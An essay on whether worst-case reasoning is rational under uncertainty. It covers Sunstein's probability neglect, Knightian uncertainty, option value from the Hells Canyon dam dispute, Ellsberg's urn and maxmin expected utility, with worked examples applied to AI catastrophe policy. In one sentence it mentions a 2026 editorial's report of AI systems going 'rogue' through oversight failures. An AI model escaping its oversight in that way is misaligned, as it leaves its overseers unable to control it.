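# Rational defenses of focusing on the worst case, and whether they apply to AI catastrophe

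## The charge that attending to the worst case is a mistake

Focusing on the worst case means choosing between options mainly by how bad their worst possible outcomes are. A traveler who takes the train for months after a plane crash chooses this way, and so does a government that bans a chemical because of a slight chance that it will poison a city's water. Most people do it sometimes. Many economists and lawyers who study risk think people do it too much, because it can lead them to ignore how likely the worst outcome is.

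The dispute matters for artificial intelligence because some researchers and executives believe that AI could lead to a catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a comparably severe and permanent loss caused by AI systems or their users. There are no past cases from which to estimate how likely that is, so people who want strong precautions emphasize how bad the outcome would be. Their critics answer that this reasoning reflects a familiar bias. But some economists, philosophers and statisticians have argued that focusing on the worst case is rational, at least under certain conditions.

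### Sunstein's charge

Cass Sunstein, an American law professor, gave the bias its usual name in *Probability Neglect* (2002), an essay written after the September 11 attacks. He argued that when a danger stirs strong emotion, people focus on how bad the outcome would be and give too little weight to how likely it is. He thought large differences in probability still affect their reactions, but much less than standard rational choice theory predicts.

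The simplest version of that theory uses expected value, which is calculated by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. A 1-in-1,000 chance of losing $900 has an expected cost of 90 cents, and a 1-in-100,000 chance of the same loss has an expected cost of just under one cent. The theory permits some caution, and Sunstein allows that someone might pay $100 to eliminate the larger risk, but it is a problem if the same person would also pay $100 to eliminate the smaller one.

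His clearest evidence is an experiment by Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*. Participants imagined that they were about to take part in a study that carried some chance of a bad result, and they stated how much they would pay to get out of it. In one version the bad result was a $20 penalty. The median participant would pay $1 to avoid a 1% chance of the penalty and $18 to avoid a 99% chance, which is roughly what expected value recommends. In the other version the bad result was a short, painful but harmless electric shock. Here the median was $7 at 1% and $10 at 99%. The probability had grown ninety-nine-fold and the payment by less than half. (Someone who valued a 1% chance at $7 and scaled up in proportion would have offered nearly $700.)

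The shock experiment is limited evidence because the shocks and payments were imaginary, and a participant might reasonably pay a few dollars to avoid the dread of waiting, which could be much the same at either probability. Another experiment in the same 2001 paper asked 40 people to choose between $50 and a kiss from a favorite film star. The kiss was preferred by 70% of those who imagined a 1% chance of getting their choice, but only 35% of those who imagined getting it for certain. *Many Labs 2* (Klein et al., 2018) repeated this experiment with 7,218 people and found 47% and 51% respectively, a small difference in the opposite direction. It did not repeat the shock experiment, so it does not directly challenge those results, but the theory of emotion and probability behind both experiments looks less secure than it did in 2002.

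Sunstein also asked 83 law students what they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. A tenfold increase in the risk raised the average payment by 173% when the question described the cancer plainly, and by 81% when it described the cancer in gruesome detail. That fits his thesis, although he reports that the difference was not statistically significant. Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2011), in *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks*, later restated the charge with a starker result. People demanded the same price to accept a painful shock whether its chance was 1% or 100%.

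Sunstein worried less about people who harm themselves by making this mistake than about what happens when frightened voters demand action and officials supply it. At Love Canal, a neighborhood in New York State next to an abandoned chemical dump, the local health department publicized controlled studies that showed little evidence of harm. This did not calm residents and seemed to make some of them more afraid. Legislators later passed a cleanup law for such sites and, by his account, did not look carefully at how likely the health benefits were. In the summer of 2001, the public fear was of shark attacks. A news search for a single month found 940 references to them, and officials adopted new regulations even though there was no reliable evidence that attacks had increased.

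Part of his remedy is to use cost-benefit analysis, and specialists at some distance from public alarm, to check whether a feared harm is likely enough to justify the expense of preventing it. He doesn't think officials should ignore baseless fear, since fear is unpleasant and keeps people from flying or opening their mail. If information doesn't reduce the fear but a cheap safeguard would, he thinks the government should provide the safeguard.

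*AI's risks are no reason for panic*, a Bloomberg editorial that The Korea Times reprinted in October 2026, makes a mild form of the same charge against fears about AI. It reviews the news that had alarmed the public, including a former researcher's warning that AI might kill everyone within the decade. It says that experts do not agree that extinction is likely, and that numerous technical analyses have found such threats "all but implausible". It attributes the recent incidents of AI systems going "rogue" mostly to faults in oversight and engineering that known security practices can fix, and calls for "prudence more than panic".

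They wrote that even unlikely risks deserve to be taken seriously, and they asked Congress to require confidential disclosure of dangerous capabilities and to pay for testing. They object that the alarm is out of proportion to the odds. Yet they give no odds, and they open by applying to AI the screenwriter William Goldman's line about the film business, "Nobody knows anything." If that is true of AI, it is hard to see how anyone could know that the public has overrated the danger. A lack of expert agreement on extinction is weak evidence that extinction is improbable, because experts also disagree about things that nobody can estimate.

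### Why people fear the worst, and whether they should

The charge conflates the psychological question of why people attend to the worst case with the question of whether it is rational to do so.

The psychological evidence favors Sunstein, though not overwhelmingly. Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues (2001), in *Risk as Feelings*, drew on clinical and physiological research to argue that emotional reactions to a risk often diverge from people's considered assessment of it. Pachur, Hertwig and Wolkewitz (2014), in *The Affect Gap in Risky Choice*, examined how this divergence affects choices. Forty students in Basel first put a price on avoiding each of twelve drug side effects, such as memory loss, insomnia and fever. They then chose between pairs of drugs with different chances of different side effects, and between pairs of lotteries in which each student's own prices replaced the side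 effects, so the two sets of choices were equivalent in monetary terms. The students picked the option with the better expected value 61.0% of the time when money was at stake and 49.4% of the time when side effects were. When Pachur and colleagues fitted decision rules to the data, the money choices often looked like a trade-off between outcome and probability. With side effects, more students seemed to compare the worst outcome of each option and ignore the probabilities.

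None of this settles the second question, because where a belief or habit came from is a poor guide to whether it is correct. A hiker who meets a bear runs because she is terrified, and running may still be the right decision. Sunstein himself uses a bear to illustrate a fast, uncalculating reaction that works extremely well. An official could also adopt a worst-case rule calmly, after long calculation, and be wrong.

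Psychological findings can show that someone focused on the worst case, but to show that this was an error, a critic must also show that usable odds were available and that they favored a different choice. The shock experiment meets the first requirement because the experimenters stated the probability. Love Canal arguably meets it too, because the health department had controlled studies. For many other dangers, nobody can state a probability with any confidence, so it is unclear what the frightened person is supposed to have neglected.

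### Risk and uncertainty

Economists have distinguished risk from uncertainty for a century. In 1921, the economist Frank Knight wrote that people use "risk" both for quantities they can measure and for something quite different. Following him, economists speak of risk when they know the possible outcomes and their probabilities, as in roulette, and of Knightian uncertainty when they can name the outcomes but cannot give them reliable probabilities. John Maynard Keynes drew the same distinction in 1937. His examples of uncertainty included the prospect of a European war and the price of copper twenty years ahead, for which he saw no scientific basis for calculating a probability.

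Writers differ in how they use the terms for unknown probabilities. *Introduction* (Weisbach 2015), an essay on legal decisions, treats Knightian uncertainty, deep uncertainty and ambiguity as names for the same condition. Decision theorists often use "ambiguity" a little more broadly, to include probabilities known only within a range. Sunstein's 2024 essay *‘We simply do not know’* calls this middle ground "bounded uncertainty", and one of its examples is a risk of catastrophe that analysts can place only somewhere between 1% and 10%. Such a range is nearly as useful as a known probability when it is very narrow, but little better than no probability when it is very wide.

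Sunstein exempts uncertainty from the charge. In the 2002 essay he wrote that when people cannot assign probabilities, it is reasonable to follow maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. He wavered over one of his own examples, the anthrax scare of October 2001. By his count, four people died and about a dozen others fell ill, and he thought the public's fear was far out of proportion. But he added that institutions had faced an unknown probability of a major health problem and were right to respond, and that this was perhaps a case of uncertainty rather than risk.

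In *Maximin*, Sunstein (2020), the best-known critic of worst-case thinking, called the maximin rule "a terrible idea for regulatory policy" in general because it is likely to reduce well-being. But he also described conditions under which it becomes attractive, including Knightian uncertainty, where the probabilities of the outcomes are unknown. Much of the argument about AI is about whether its dangers fall into this category.

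### What three rules recommend

A small example shows how much this matters. Suppose a government must either allow a new technology or restrict it, and cannot tell in advance whether the state of the world will be good, ordinary or bad. The numbers give the value of each result on a common scale, and the last two columns are calculated from the first three.

| | Good state | Ordinary state | Bad state | Worst outcome | Largest regret |
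|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 100 | 10 | −1000 | −1000 | 950 |
| Restrict | 20 | 8 | −50 | −50 | 80 |

Calculating expected value requires probabilities. If the bad state has probability p and the good and ordinary states are equally likely, allowing the technology is worth 55(1 − p) − 1000p, or 55 − 1055p, where 55 is the average of 100 and 10. Restricting it is worth 14(1 − p) − 50p, or 14 − 64p. Restricting is therefore better only when 991p is greater than 41, which means p is above about 4.1%. When p is 1%, allowing is worth about 44 and restricting about 13. When p is 10%, allowing is worth −50.5 and restricting 7.6.

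The threshold also depends on the equal split between the good and ordinary states. If the good state were impossible, the threshold would drop to about 0.2%, because there would be little to gain by allowing the technology. If the ordinary state were impossible instead, the threshold would rise to about 7.8%.

Under maximin, only the worst entry in each row matters. The worst outcome is −50 for restricting and −1000 for allowing, so maximin selects restriction. Another rule, minimax regret, selects the option with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is the shortfall from the best choice in a given state. In the good state, restricting yields 20 when allowing would have yielded 100, a regret of 80. In the bad state, allowing yields 950 less than restricting would have, so minimax regret also selects restriction. Neither calculation uses p, so both rules select restriction whether the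 probability of the bad state is one half or one in a million.

If the probability p is one in a million, following that advice gives up about 41 points of expected value to guard against something that will almost certainly never happen. The charge of probability neglect is fair if the government knows the odds. But suppose it knows only that p is between 1% and 10%. Expected value favors allowing at one end of that range and restricting at the other, so it cannot settle the choice without a specific value for p.

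One old suggestion is to treat every state as equally likely when nothing is known about the odds. With three states, the bad one gets a probability of one third, and restriction is easily the better choice. But if an analyst divided the same future into twelve good states, twelve ordinary ones and one bad one, the bad state would get 4%, and the government would allow the technology. *‘We simply do not know’* contains the blunter objection that not knowing the odds is no reason to believe they are equal.

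Maximin and minimax regret agree here only because of the particular numbers. If the good outcome of allowing were worth more than 970 instead of 100, the regret from restricting would exceed 950 and minimax regret would favor allowing. Maximin would still favor restricting, because it takes no account of lost benefits. That is a serious weakness in the case of AI, where the hoped-for gains are also very large. Sunstein argues in *‘We simply do not know’* that eliminating the worst cases associated with AI would also mean giving up extraordinary gains in health, safety and wealth.

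Missing probabilities weaken the accusation of neglect, but they don't show that the worst case should decide the matter. In *Rationally Arbitrary Decisions in Administrative Law*, Vermeule argues that under genuine uncertainty an agency may have no direct reason to prefer one option to another, and that even flipping a coin can be rational. Defending a focus on the worst case therefore takes a further reason, and the literature offers several. If a step cannot be undone, waiting has a value of its own, which economists call quasi-option value, because one may learn something before having to decide. A person who has only a range of plausible probabilities can choose consistently by using the least favorable of them, as the rule of maxmin expected utility recommends. Some kinds of damage have fat tails, meaning that the probability of more extreme outcomes falls so slowly that those outcomes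 can dominate the average. When they do, maximizing expected value also requires attention to the worst cases. Simple rules that deliberately ignore some information, including probabilities, sometimes do better than elaborate calculations when the data are too thin to support good estimates.

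## A dam in Hells Canyon and the value of waiting to learn

A dispute over a dam did much to shape the economics of irreversible decisions. The Snake River runs between Idaho and Oregon through Hells Canyon, the deepest gorge in North America. The canyon is steep and narrow and carries a lot of water, which makes it an excellent place to generate electricity. In the 1960s two power suppliers wanted to build a dam there, called High Mountain Sheep, and needed a license from the Federal Power Commission. Their opponents wanted to keep the canyon wild.

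John Krutilla, an economist at the research organization Resources for the Future, testified at the commission's hearings. In a 1958 book, he and Otto Eckstein had compared rival plans for damming the canyon by the power, flood control and navigation each would provide, and had treated its beauty as a matter outside economics. Banzhaf's history, *The Environmental Turn in Natural Resource Economics*, describes how he changed his mind. By 1967 Krutilla was arguing that the loss of a unique landscape is an economic cost like any other, because many people care about keeping it.

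### What the canyon had to be worth

*Evaluating Benefits of Environmental Resources with Special Application to the Hells Canyon* (Krutilla and Cicchetti, 1972) set out the calculation, and *The Economics of Environmental Preservation* (Fisher, Krutilla and Cicchetti, 1972) added a mathematical model. Both papers start from how the value of each use of the canyon would change over time. The benefit of a dam is the money it saves compared with the cheapest alternative source of power. Costs at thermal power stations had been falling by about 4.5% a year for two decades, so the saving would shrink as the dam aged. The value of the wild canyon would rise, because more people with more money wanted to visit such places and nobody could make another one.

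The economists could not put a figure on everything the canyon was worth, so they calculated how large the benefit of preserving it would have to be in the first year to match the dam. They discounted future benefits at 9% a year, which made the dam's net benefits worth about $13.8 million in total. One dollar of preservation benefit in the first year, growing afterwards as they expected demand to grow, was worth $172.35 in total. Dividing the first total by the second gives a required first-year benefit of $80,122.

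They then estimated the annual value of recreation in the canyon. State game agencies had counted its visitors, and the projection for 1976 was 84,000 days of fishing and other use along the river. At $5 a day that came to $420,000, and hunting brought the total to $895,000, about eleven times the amount required. A conventional analysis would have compared the $895,000 with the dam's average annual benefit of $2.9 million and favored the dam.

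The conclusion holds under the other growth and discount rates that the economists tabulated, for which the required amount ranged from about $40,000 to $147,000, but it depends heavily on demand continuing to grow. At a 9% discount rate, a benefit that stays the same forever is worth about eleven times its annual amount, so without growth the canyon would have needed to provide about $1.24 million a year, more than the estimated $895,000. Steady growth of roughly 2.5% a year would have closed the gap. That is well below the growth the economists assumed, with visits increasing by 10% a year at first and the value of each visit by 5%, but it is still a forecast. The values per day were also the economists' own estimates, which they considered conservative, and not the result of a systematic study of demand.

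Congress ended the dispute in December 1975, when it created a national recreation area in the canyon and barred the dam.

Fisher and colleagues modeled how irreversibility affects the decision to build a dam. If a developer could restore a canyon at no cost, it should compare the benefits of developing and preserving the canyon each year and switch whenever the balance changed. When a dam is permanent, it can be right to reject it even if current benefits favor building, if people would soon want to remove it and could not. In Hells Canyon, the balance was going to shift steadily against the dam, so Fisher and colleagues concluded that anyone who built it should do so "immediately, if at all".

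The calculation treats the expected trends as if they were known, so it is not yet an argument for waiting to learn, and Krutilla and Cicchetti say that they left out the value of keeping an option open. But the economists did notice that the two choices differ in what happens if the forecast is wrong. If energy costs stopped falling, a later government could still build the dam, but if the government built the dam and then found that it had underestimated the canyon's value, it could not undo the decision. (Energy prices did rise sharply the next year, with the oil shock of 1973.)

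### The value of learning before choosing

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, derived a general result from this difference, and the French economist Claude Henry published a similar one the same year. When a project is irreversible, its consequences are uncertain, and information about them is on the way, a planner who compares the expected value of building now with that of never building will undervalue waiting. The comparison leaves out the option of waiting, learning more, and then deciding.

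A small example shows the size of the mistake. A planner can develop a valley now, in the next period, or not at all. Development is permanent and yields 6.5 in each period. Preservation yields 5 in the first period and either 12 or 2 in the second, with equal probability, depending on how much people turn out to value the valley. The planner learns which before the second decision.

| Plan | Total if the valley proves valuable | Total if it does not | Expected total |
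|---|---|---|---|
| Develop now | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| Preserve throughout | 17 | 7 | 12 |
| Preserve, learn, then choose | 17 | 11.5 | 14.25 |

A planner who considered only the first two plans would develop the valley, since 13 is more than 12. The third plan is better than either. If the news is good, the planner keeps the valley and gets 12 in the second period. If the news is bad, the planner develops it and gets 6.5. The average is 9.25, and adding the 5 from the first period gives a total of 14.25.

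Quasi-option value is 14.25 minus 12, or 2.25. It measures how much the prospect of learning adds to the value of preserving the valley now. If D is the value of developing in the second period and P is the uncertain value of preserving, the general formula is:

quasi-option value = E[max(D, P)] − max(D, E[P])

Here E means the expected value and max means the larger of two numbers. The first term, 9.25 in the example, is the expected value for a planner who learns P before choosing a use. The second term, 7, is the expected value for a planner who must choose based on the average. The difference is never negative, because a planner who receives information can always ignore it.

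The information is useful only if it arrives before the second choice. If it arrives later, the planner has to go by the average, keeps the valley because 7 is more than 6.5, and ends up with an expected total of 12. Quasi-option value is then zero, and developing now is the best plan again. The OECD's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment* likewise says, in its chapter on the subject, that delay gains nothing if the ignorance will never be resolved.

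Irreversibility is essential too. If the planner could restore a developed valley for free, the best plan would be to develop now, collect 6.5, and restore the valley if the news was good. That plan would be worth 15.75, and the prospect of learning would be no reason to wait.

### Flexibility is not the same as caution

This argument is an expected value calculation that includes a plan people tend to forget. It does not require the planner to be afraid, assume the worst will happen, or even dislike risk, so Sunstein's charge of probability neglect does not apply to it.

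The best choice depends on q, the probability that the valley proves valuable. Waiting to learn is worth 5 + 12q + 6.5(1 − q), or 11.5 + 5.5q, which is more than the 13 from developing at once only when q is above about 27%. Preserving the valley without any prospect of learning is worth 7 + 10q, which is more than 13 only when q is above 60%. Between 27% and 60%, the planner should wait only because of the prospect of learning. Below 27%, the planner should develop the valley at once, even though this will sometimes destroy something that people would have treasured.

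In this example, a planner following maximin would develop immediately instead of waiting, because developing now guarantees 13 and waiting may end with 11.5, even though waiting has the better average. Although the option argument weights extinction by its probability, a preference for flexibility will often lead to the same choice as a focus on the worst case, because the worst outcomes people have in mind, such as the extinction of a species, are usually permanent.

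It also requires the planner to know the chance that the valley will prove valuable, and to have some idea of what the evidence will look like and when it will arrive. Under Knightian uncertainty, the planner doesn't know that chance and so can't calculate the figure of 14.25. The planner still knows that a plan with a later choice in it can't be worth less than the same plan without one, but not whether the later choice is worth more than what is lost by waiting for it.

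### When the prospect of better science favors using more

The planner in the valley faces an all-or-nothing choice. Many other decisions are about amounts, such as how much carbon dioxide to emit, and the result is less certain for these. In *Information and the concept of option value*, Hanemann (1989) found that some conclusions about option value need modifying when a planner can choose among many levels of development.

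Larry Epstein published a general test in 1980. Take a substance that may turn out to be harmful, and ask how using one more unit of it today changes the best result that people can achieve in the future. The answer depends on how likely they think it is that the substance is dangerous. According to Epstein's condition, the prospect of better information reduces the best amount to use today if that marginal effect is a concave function of the probabilities, and increases it if the function is convex. (A concave function bends downward, like an arch.)

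This happens because better information spreads beliefs out. After a good study, someone who now gives the danger a 50% chance will probably end up well above or below 50%. Averaging a concave function over this wider spread gives a lower number, which makes using one more unit today seem less worthwhile. If the function is convex, the average is higher and using the unit seems more worthwhile.

The test is hard to use because in many models one cannot easily tell whether the function is concave, convex or neither. Gollier, Jullien and Treich got further by studying one particular problem in *Scientific progress and irreversibility* (2000). In their model, people consume a good in two periods, and some of what they consume in the first period remains in the environment. The good may prove toxic, and the damage in the second period is the accumulated amount multiplied by a severity that nobody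 yet knows. Scientists may report on the severity before the second period begins. They ask whether people who expect a report should consume less in the first period than otherwise identical people who expect none.

People who will get a report can adapt to it, so on average they will be better off later, which gives them less reason to cut back now. But their later exposure will vary more, because they will consume heavily if the report is reassuring, and that extra uncertainty is a reason to cut back now.

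Which effect is stronger depends on the utility function v, which converts consumption into well-being. Economists measure risk aversion by A = −v″/v′ and prudence by P = −v‴/v″. Prudence is how strongly an uncertain future leads someone to save. Gollier and colleagues found that the prospect of better science justifies using less now only if P is more than twice A. For a common family of utility functions with a single parameter γ, risk aversion at consumption x is γ/x and prudence is (γ + 1)/x, so the condition becomes γ < 1.

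It is far from clear that people meet this condition. The paper notes that econometric estimates of γ run from 0.1 to 100, and that it would have to be around 30 to explain why stocks have paid so much more than safe bonds. If γ is above 1, expecting better science is a reason to consume more of the suspect good today, at least as long as people can undo the accumulation later.

The paper then rules out that possibility by requiring that the accumulated stock fall no faster than it decays naturally. This constraint creates a separate reason to consume less now. In a simulation with γ at 0.5 and no constraint, moving from no information to the highest level modeled cut first-period consumption from 10 to 4. With the constraint, it fell from 10 to less than 2. With γ at 2, the two effects opposed each other, and extra information lowered consumption at some levels and raised it at others.

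This model therefore gives only conditional support to *the precautionary principle*, the idea that serious possible harm can justify preventive action before anyone has proved it likely. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, a paper from Resources for the Future, is more favorable to precaution and concludes that irreversibility and learning justify holding back in more cases than economists had recognized. But it also finds that the effect fails when people are very unwilling to shift consumption between periods. In the standard model a high γ also represents that unwillingness, so the two papers roughly agree on when the case for precaution runs into difficulty.

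These complications matter more for greenhouse gases than for Hells Canyon, because a single dam is close to the all-or-nothing case for which Arrow, Fisher and Henry proved their result.

### Precautions can be irreversible too

The economist Charles Kolstad pointed out in 1996 that precautions can be permanent too. If a country builds expensive equipment to control pollution and then learns that the pollution does little damage, it cannot get the money back. Robert Pindyck, who studies irreversible investment, has made a similar argument about environmental policy. Because committing money to a precaution also closes off an option, the expectation of more information may be a reason to delay the precaution.

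Suppose, for example, that preserving the valley now means building a replacement power station at a cost of 2. If the planner could sell the station at full price on learning that the valley was not worth keeping, the expected cost would be only 1, and waiting would be worth 13.25, still better than developing. If nobody will buy the station, the cost is 2 whatever the planner learns, so waiting is worth 12.25 and developing now is better. The loss of the valley is equally permanent in both versions, so the different answers depend on whether the planner can recover the cost of the precaution.

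So someone who wants to delay a project has to compare how permanent, large and likely its harm would be with the permanent losses from delay. Showing that the harm is irreversible is not enough. Models of how fast to adopt AI also have to weigh permanent losses from adopting against those from waiting.

A planner deciding whether to keep the choice open should use a smaller number than the quasi-option value of 2.25. Preserving the valley is worth 14.25, but it means giving up the 13 that development would have provided, so waiting is better by only 1.25. Economists call this difference the Dixit–Pindyck option value, after Pindyck and his co-author Avinash Dixit. As Traeger (2014) explains, the quasi-option value measures the value of learning if one preserves, and the Dixit–Pindyck value measures the net value of preserving when one will learn. *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry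 option values are not equivalent* splits the Dixit–Pindyck value into the quasi-option value and the value of postponing regardless of uncertainty. In the valley those are 2.25 and −1, because postponing without information would leave the planner with 12 instead of 13.

### What "irreversible" means

Sunstein accepts the argument for flexibility and has built a legal principle on it. His Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle, which he discusses again in *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (2018), calls for paying a premium to freeze the status quo and keep options open while new information comes in. He thinks this makes sense in many settings. He also sees the principle as implicit in many international agreements and in the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires American agencies to study their projects' environmental effects.

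The premium for keeping a choice open has a limit. In the valley, the planner should give up at most 1.25 to do so, and less if good news were less likely. A rule against every irreversible step would ignore that limit. It would also forbid almost everything, since strictly speaking nobody can take back time or money once it is used.

A useful principle therefore needs a narrower meaning of "irreversible", and Sunstein distinguishes several. Some losses are irreparable because nothing can restore what existed before, as when a species dies out. In other cases people can do something, but not enough, or outsiders can never know whether they have done enough. For example, a family that loses its home to a reservoir may receive the full market price, but no official can tell whether the money has made up for the loss.

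These meanings support different conclusions. If a loss is permanent and evidence about its size is coming, it may be worth giving something up to keep the option of avoiding it. If "irreparable" means only that money is a poor substitute for what people lost, the loss is larger than its price suggests, and a planner should give it more weight. That may justify refusing the reservoir altogether, but it justifies postponing the decision only if the planner expects to learn something in the meantime.

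## Bets on an urn of unknown contents

The planner knew the chance that the valley would prove valuable, but often there is no such number, or only a range. Economists have studied this problem mainly by using an urn that Daniel Ellsberg described in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961). It holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Before someone draws a ball at random, the reader chooses between a bet on red and a bet on black, and then between a bet on "red or yellow" and a bet on "black or yellow".

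| Bet | Red ball | Black ball | Yellow ball | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | $100 | $0 | $0 | 1/3 |
| Black | $0 | $100 | $0 | 0 to 2/3 |
| Red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 | 1/3 to 1 |
| Black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 | 2/3 |

Most of the people Ellsberg asked preferred betting on red to betting on black, and preferred betting on black or yellow to betting on red or yellow. Each time they chose the bet whose chance of winning they knew.

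No assignment of probabilities fits both choices. If r, b and y are the probabilities of drawing red, black and yellow, someone who prefers a bet on red to a bet on black because it is likelier to win must think r > b. Someone who prefers a bet on black or yellow to a bet on red or yellow for the same reason must think b + y > r + y, which means b > r. Dislike of risk can't explain the choices either, because every bet pays $100 or nothing, so only the chance of winning should matter.

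The choices also break a rule central to the statistician Leonard Savage's 1954 theory of rational choice. Savage proved that anyone whose choices obey certain axioms acts as if they assign a personal probability to every event and maximize expected utility, where utility is how much an outcome is worth to them. One axiom, the sure-thing principle, requires people to ignore any state of the world in which both options pay the same. In the urn, yellow pays nothing under either of the first two bets and $100 under either of the last two. If yellow is ignored, both choices are between red and black, so a person who picks red the first time should pick the red-or-yellow bet the second time.

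Maximin does no better at explaining the pattern. All four bets can pay nothing, so someone who looked only at the worst payoff would be indifferent among them. Minimax regret also fails, because a yellow ball causes no regret in either choice and the other colors cause the same regrets in both.

### Mistake or sensible caution?

Ellsberg relied on informal questioning and gave no counts. A few economists, including Paul Samuelson, told him they would obey the axioms. Others broke them cheerfully, and Howard Raiffa broke them but felt guilty. Ellsberg was impressed that several careful people, including Savage, stuck to their choices after he had shown them that those choices conflicted with the axioms. Later laboratory evidence is less favorable to Ellsberg's view. Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve, in *How Much Ambiguity Aversion?*, looked for the point at which people become indifferent between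 known and unknown odds, and found that ambiguity aversion, the preference for known odds, was only a secondary phenomenon.

The preference also has a limit. According to Ellsberg, many people would still bet on red if one red ball were removed, but they would switch if the odds on red became bad enough. Unlike people who pay almost as much to avoid a 1% chance of a shock as a 99% chance, they are weighing the odds against how well they know them.

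Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, think the pattern is an understandable mistake. In ordinary life, a stranger who offers a bet on black may have filled the urn, so it is wise to refuse. People carry this habit into experiments where nobody can manipulate the odds. This explanation is plausible, and if it is right, the preference should weaken when people are sure that no opponent is involved.

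Another difficulty arises if the person may choose which of the two doubtful colors to bet on. Tossing a fair coin to decide between black and yellow makes the chance of winning half of 60 in 90, or one third, whatever the mix of black and yellow. Betting on red gives the same chance, so a person with a free choice of color has no reason to avoid the doubtful ones. Ellsberg knew of this strategy and ruled it out by not letting people choose the color. A government cannot do the same as the bettor, because it cannot randomize over which state of the world will be the harmful one.

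When the bets are fixed, the case for calling the pattern an error is weaker. Ellsberg imagined an exasperated defender of Savage objecting that a person's best estimate already accounts for the bad possibilities, so giving them extra weight counts them twice. He answered that someone who knows that an estimate rests on little evidence may reasonably want an option that will do tolerably well if the estimate is wrong. For example, someone may give red a probability of one third because 30 of the 90 balls are red, and give black one third because they have no reason to think black more or less likely than yellow. Looking inside the urn could change the estimate for black but not the one for red.

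### The lowest expected utility over a set of probabilities

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, turned this kind of caution into a precise rule, which they published in a journal in 1989. A person with too little information to settle on one probability distribution considers a set of them, called C. The value of an option f is its expected utility under whichever distribution in the set is least favorable to it:

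V(f) = min E_P[u(f)], taken over every P in C

Here u is utility and E_P is the expected value when P gives the probabilities. In the urn, the natural set contains every distribution in which red has probability 1/3 and black and yellow share the other 2/3. If utility is proportional to money, the bet on red is worth $33.33 under the rule, and the bet on black is worth nothing, since there may be no black balls. The bet on red or yellow is also worth $33.33, since there may be no yellow balls, and the bet on black or yellow is worth $66.67. A person who follows the rule therefore makes both of the usual choices.

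If the person had reason to think there were between 27 and 33 black balls, the black bet would be worth $30 and the red-or-yellow bet $63.33. The person would have the same preferences but would pay much less to act on them.

Gilboa and Schmeidler derived the rule from axioms about preferences. In standard theory, if someone prefers f to g, mixing each with the same third option must not reverse the preference. Gilboa and Schmeidler require this only when the third option gives the same result in every state, because mixing in anything else might hedge one option better than the other. They add an axiom of uncertainty aversion, under which someone who is indifferent between two options must consider any mixture of them at least as good as either. In the coin toss example, bets on black and on yellow are each worth nothing to someone who fears the least favorable urn, but the mixture is worth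 $33.33.

Together with more familiar conditions, such as complete and transitive preferences, these axioms hold exactly when a person's choices fit the formula for some utility function and some closed, convex set of probabilities. Unless the person is indifferent between all options, the choices determine the set uniquely. But the proof derives the set from the person's preferences and doesn't establish which set someone ought to have.

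That gap matters a great deal outside the urn, as in the earlier example of a government that must allow or restrict a new technology. When the bad state has probability p and the good and ordinary states are equally likely, allowing is worth 55 − 1055p and restricting is worth 14 − 64p. Both values fall as p rises, so the least favorable probability for either option is the highest one the government considers possible.

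| Probabilities admitted for the bad state | Lowest value of allowing | Lowest value of restricting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 1% | 44.5 | 13.4 | Allow |
| 1% to 4% | 12.8 | 11.4 | Allow |
| 1% to 10% | −50.5 | 7.6 | Restrict |
| 0% to 100% | −1000 | −50 | Restrict |

The rule is ordinary expected value when the range contains a single probability and maximin when it contains every probability, so the last row repeats the worst entries of the original payoff table. A government that uses the rule with a range in between is not committing probability neglect, since evidence that lowered the top of the range from 10% to 4% would change its decision.

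Still, the result depends mostly on which set of probabilities the government admits. The bottom of the range has no effect here, so a government that admits anything from one in a million to 10% for the bad state acts as if it were sure of 10%. If the government also doubts that the good and ordinary states are equally likely, and admits every possible split between them, the 1% to 4% range gives −30.4 for allowing and 5.7 for restricting, which reverses the choice.

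The number of balls in the urn determines which probabilities are possible, but for a new technology someone has to choose which probabilities to consider. If a government included every expert's estimate and acted on the worst case, its most pessimistic expert would determine the decision.

*Objective and Subjective Rationality* calls a choice "objectively rational" if its expected utility is at least as high as the alternative's under every probability in the set, and "subjectively rational" if its lowest expected utility is at least as high as the alternative's lowest. With a range of 5% to 10%, restricting the technology is objectively rational because it is better at every point. With a range of 1% to 10%, it is only subjectively rational. An official who favors restriction can then say that the choice is consistent and cautious, but someone who believes the true figure is 2% has no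 reason to be persuaded.

### Giving the worst case less than full weight

Ellsberg himself thought that attending only to the least favorable probabilities would waste evidence. He proposed to score each option by

ρ × (expected value under the best estimate) + (1 − ρ) × (lowest expected value)

where ρ is the person's confidence in the estimate, from 0 to 1. In his example, winning is worth 6, the best estimate is an even split of black and yellow, and ρ is 1/4. Red then scores 2 and black 0.5, while red or yellow scores 2.5 and black or yellow 4. If a sample from the urn raises ρ to 3/4, black rises to 1.5 and red or yellow to 3.5. The usual pattern survives, but the person cares less about it.

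Suppose the government's best estimate of the probability of the bad state is 2%, but it can't rule out anything from 1% to 10%. On the best estimate, allowing is worth 33.9 and restricting 12.7. When the government combines these with the lowest values in the table, it should allow the technology only if ρ is above about 0.73. So a government that doesn't trust its estimate enough can restrict a technology it thinks will probably turn out well.

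Ellsberg noticed that his rule favors familiar practices, whose risks people think they know, over innovations whose odds are unclear. But the familiar practice may be more dangerous, and he warned that people may be confident in its odds because they ignore "some treacherous possibilities".

The economist Leonid Hurwicz had suggested a cruder compromise, a weighted average of an option's best and worst payoffs. If w is the weight on the worst payoff, allowing the technology scores 100 − 1100w and restricting it scores 20 − 70w, so allowing wins only if w is below about 7.8%. That is also the threshold for the probability of the bad state when the ordinary state is impossible. But w is supposed to measure how pessimistic the chooser is, and no evidence about the technology could show whether 5% or 10% was the right weight. Hurwicz's rule for payoffs can't explain the urn choices, because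 all four bets have the same best and worst payoffs.

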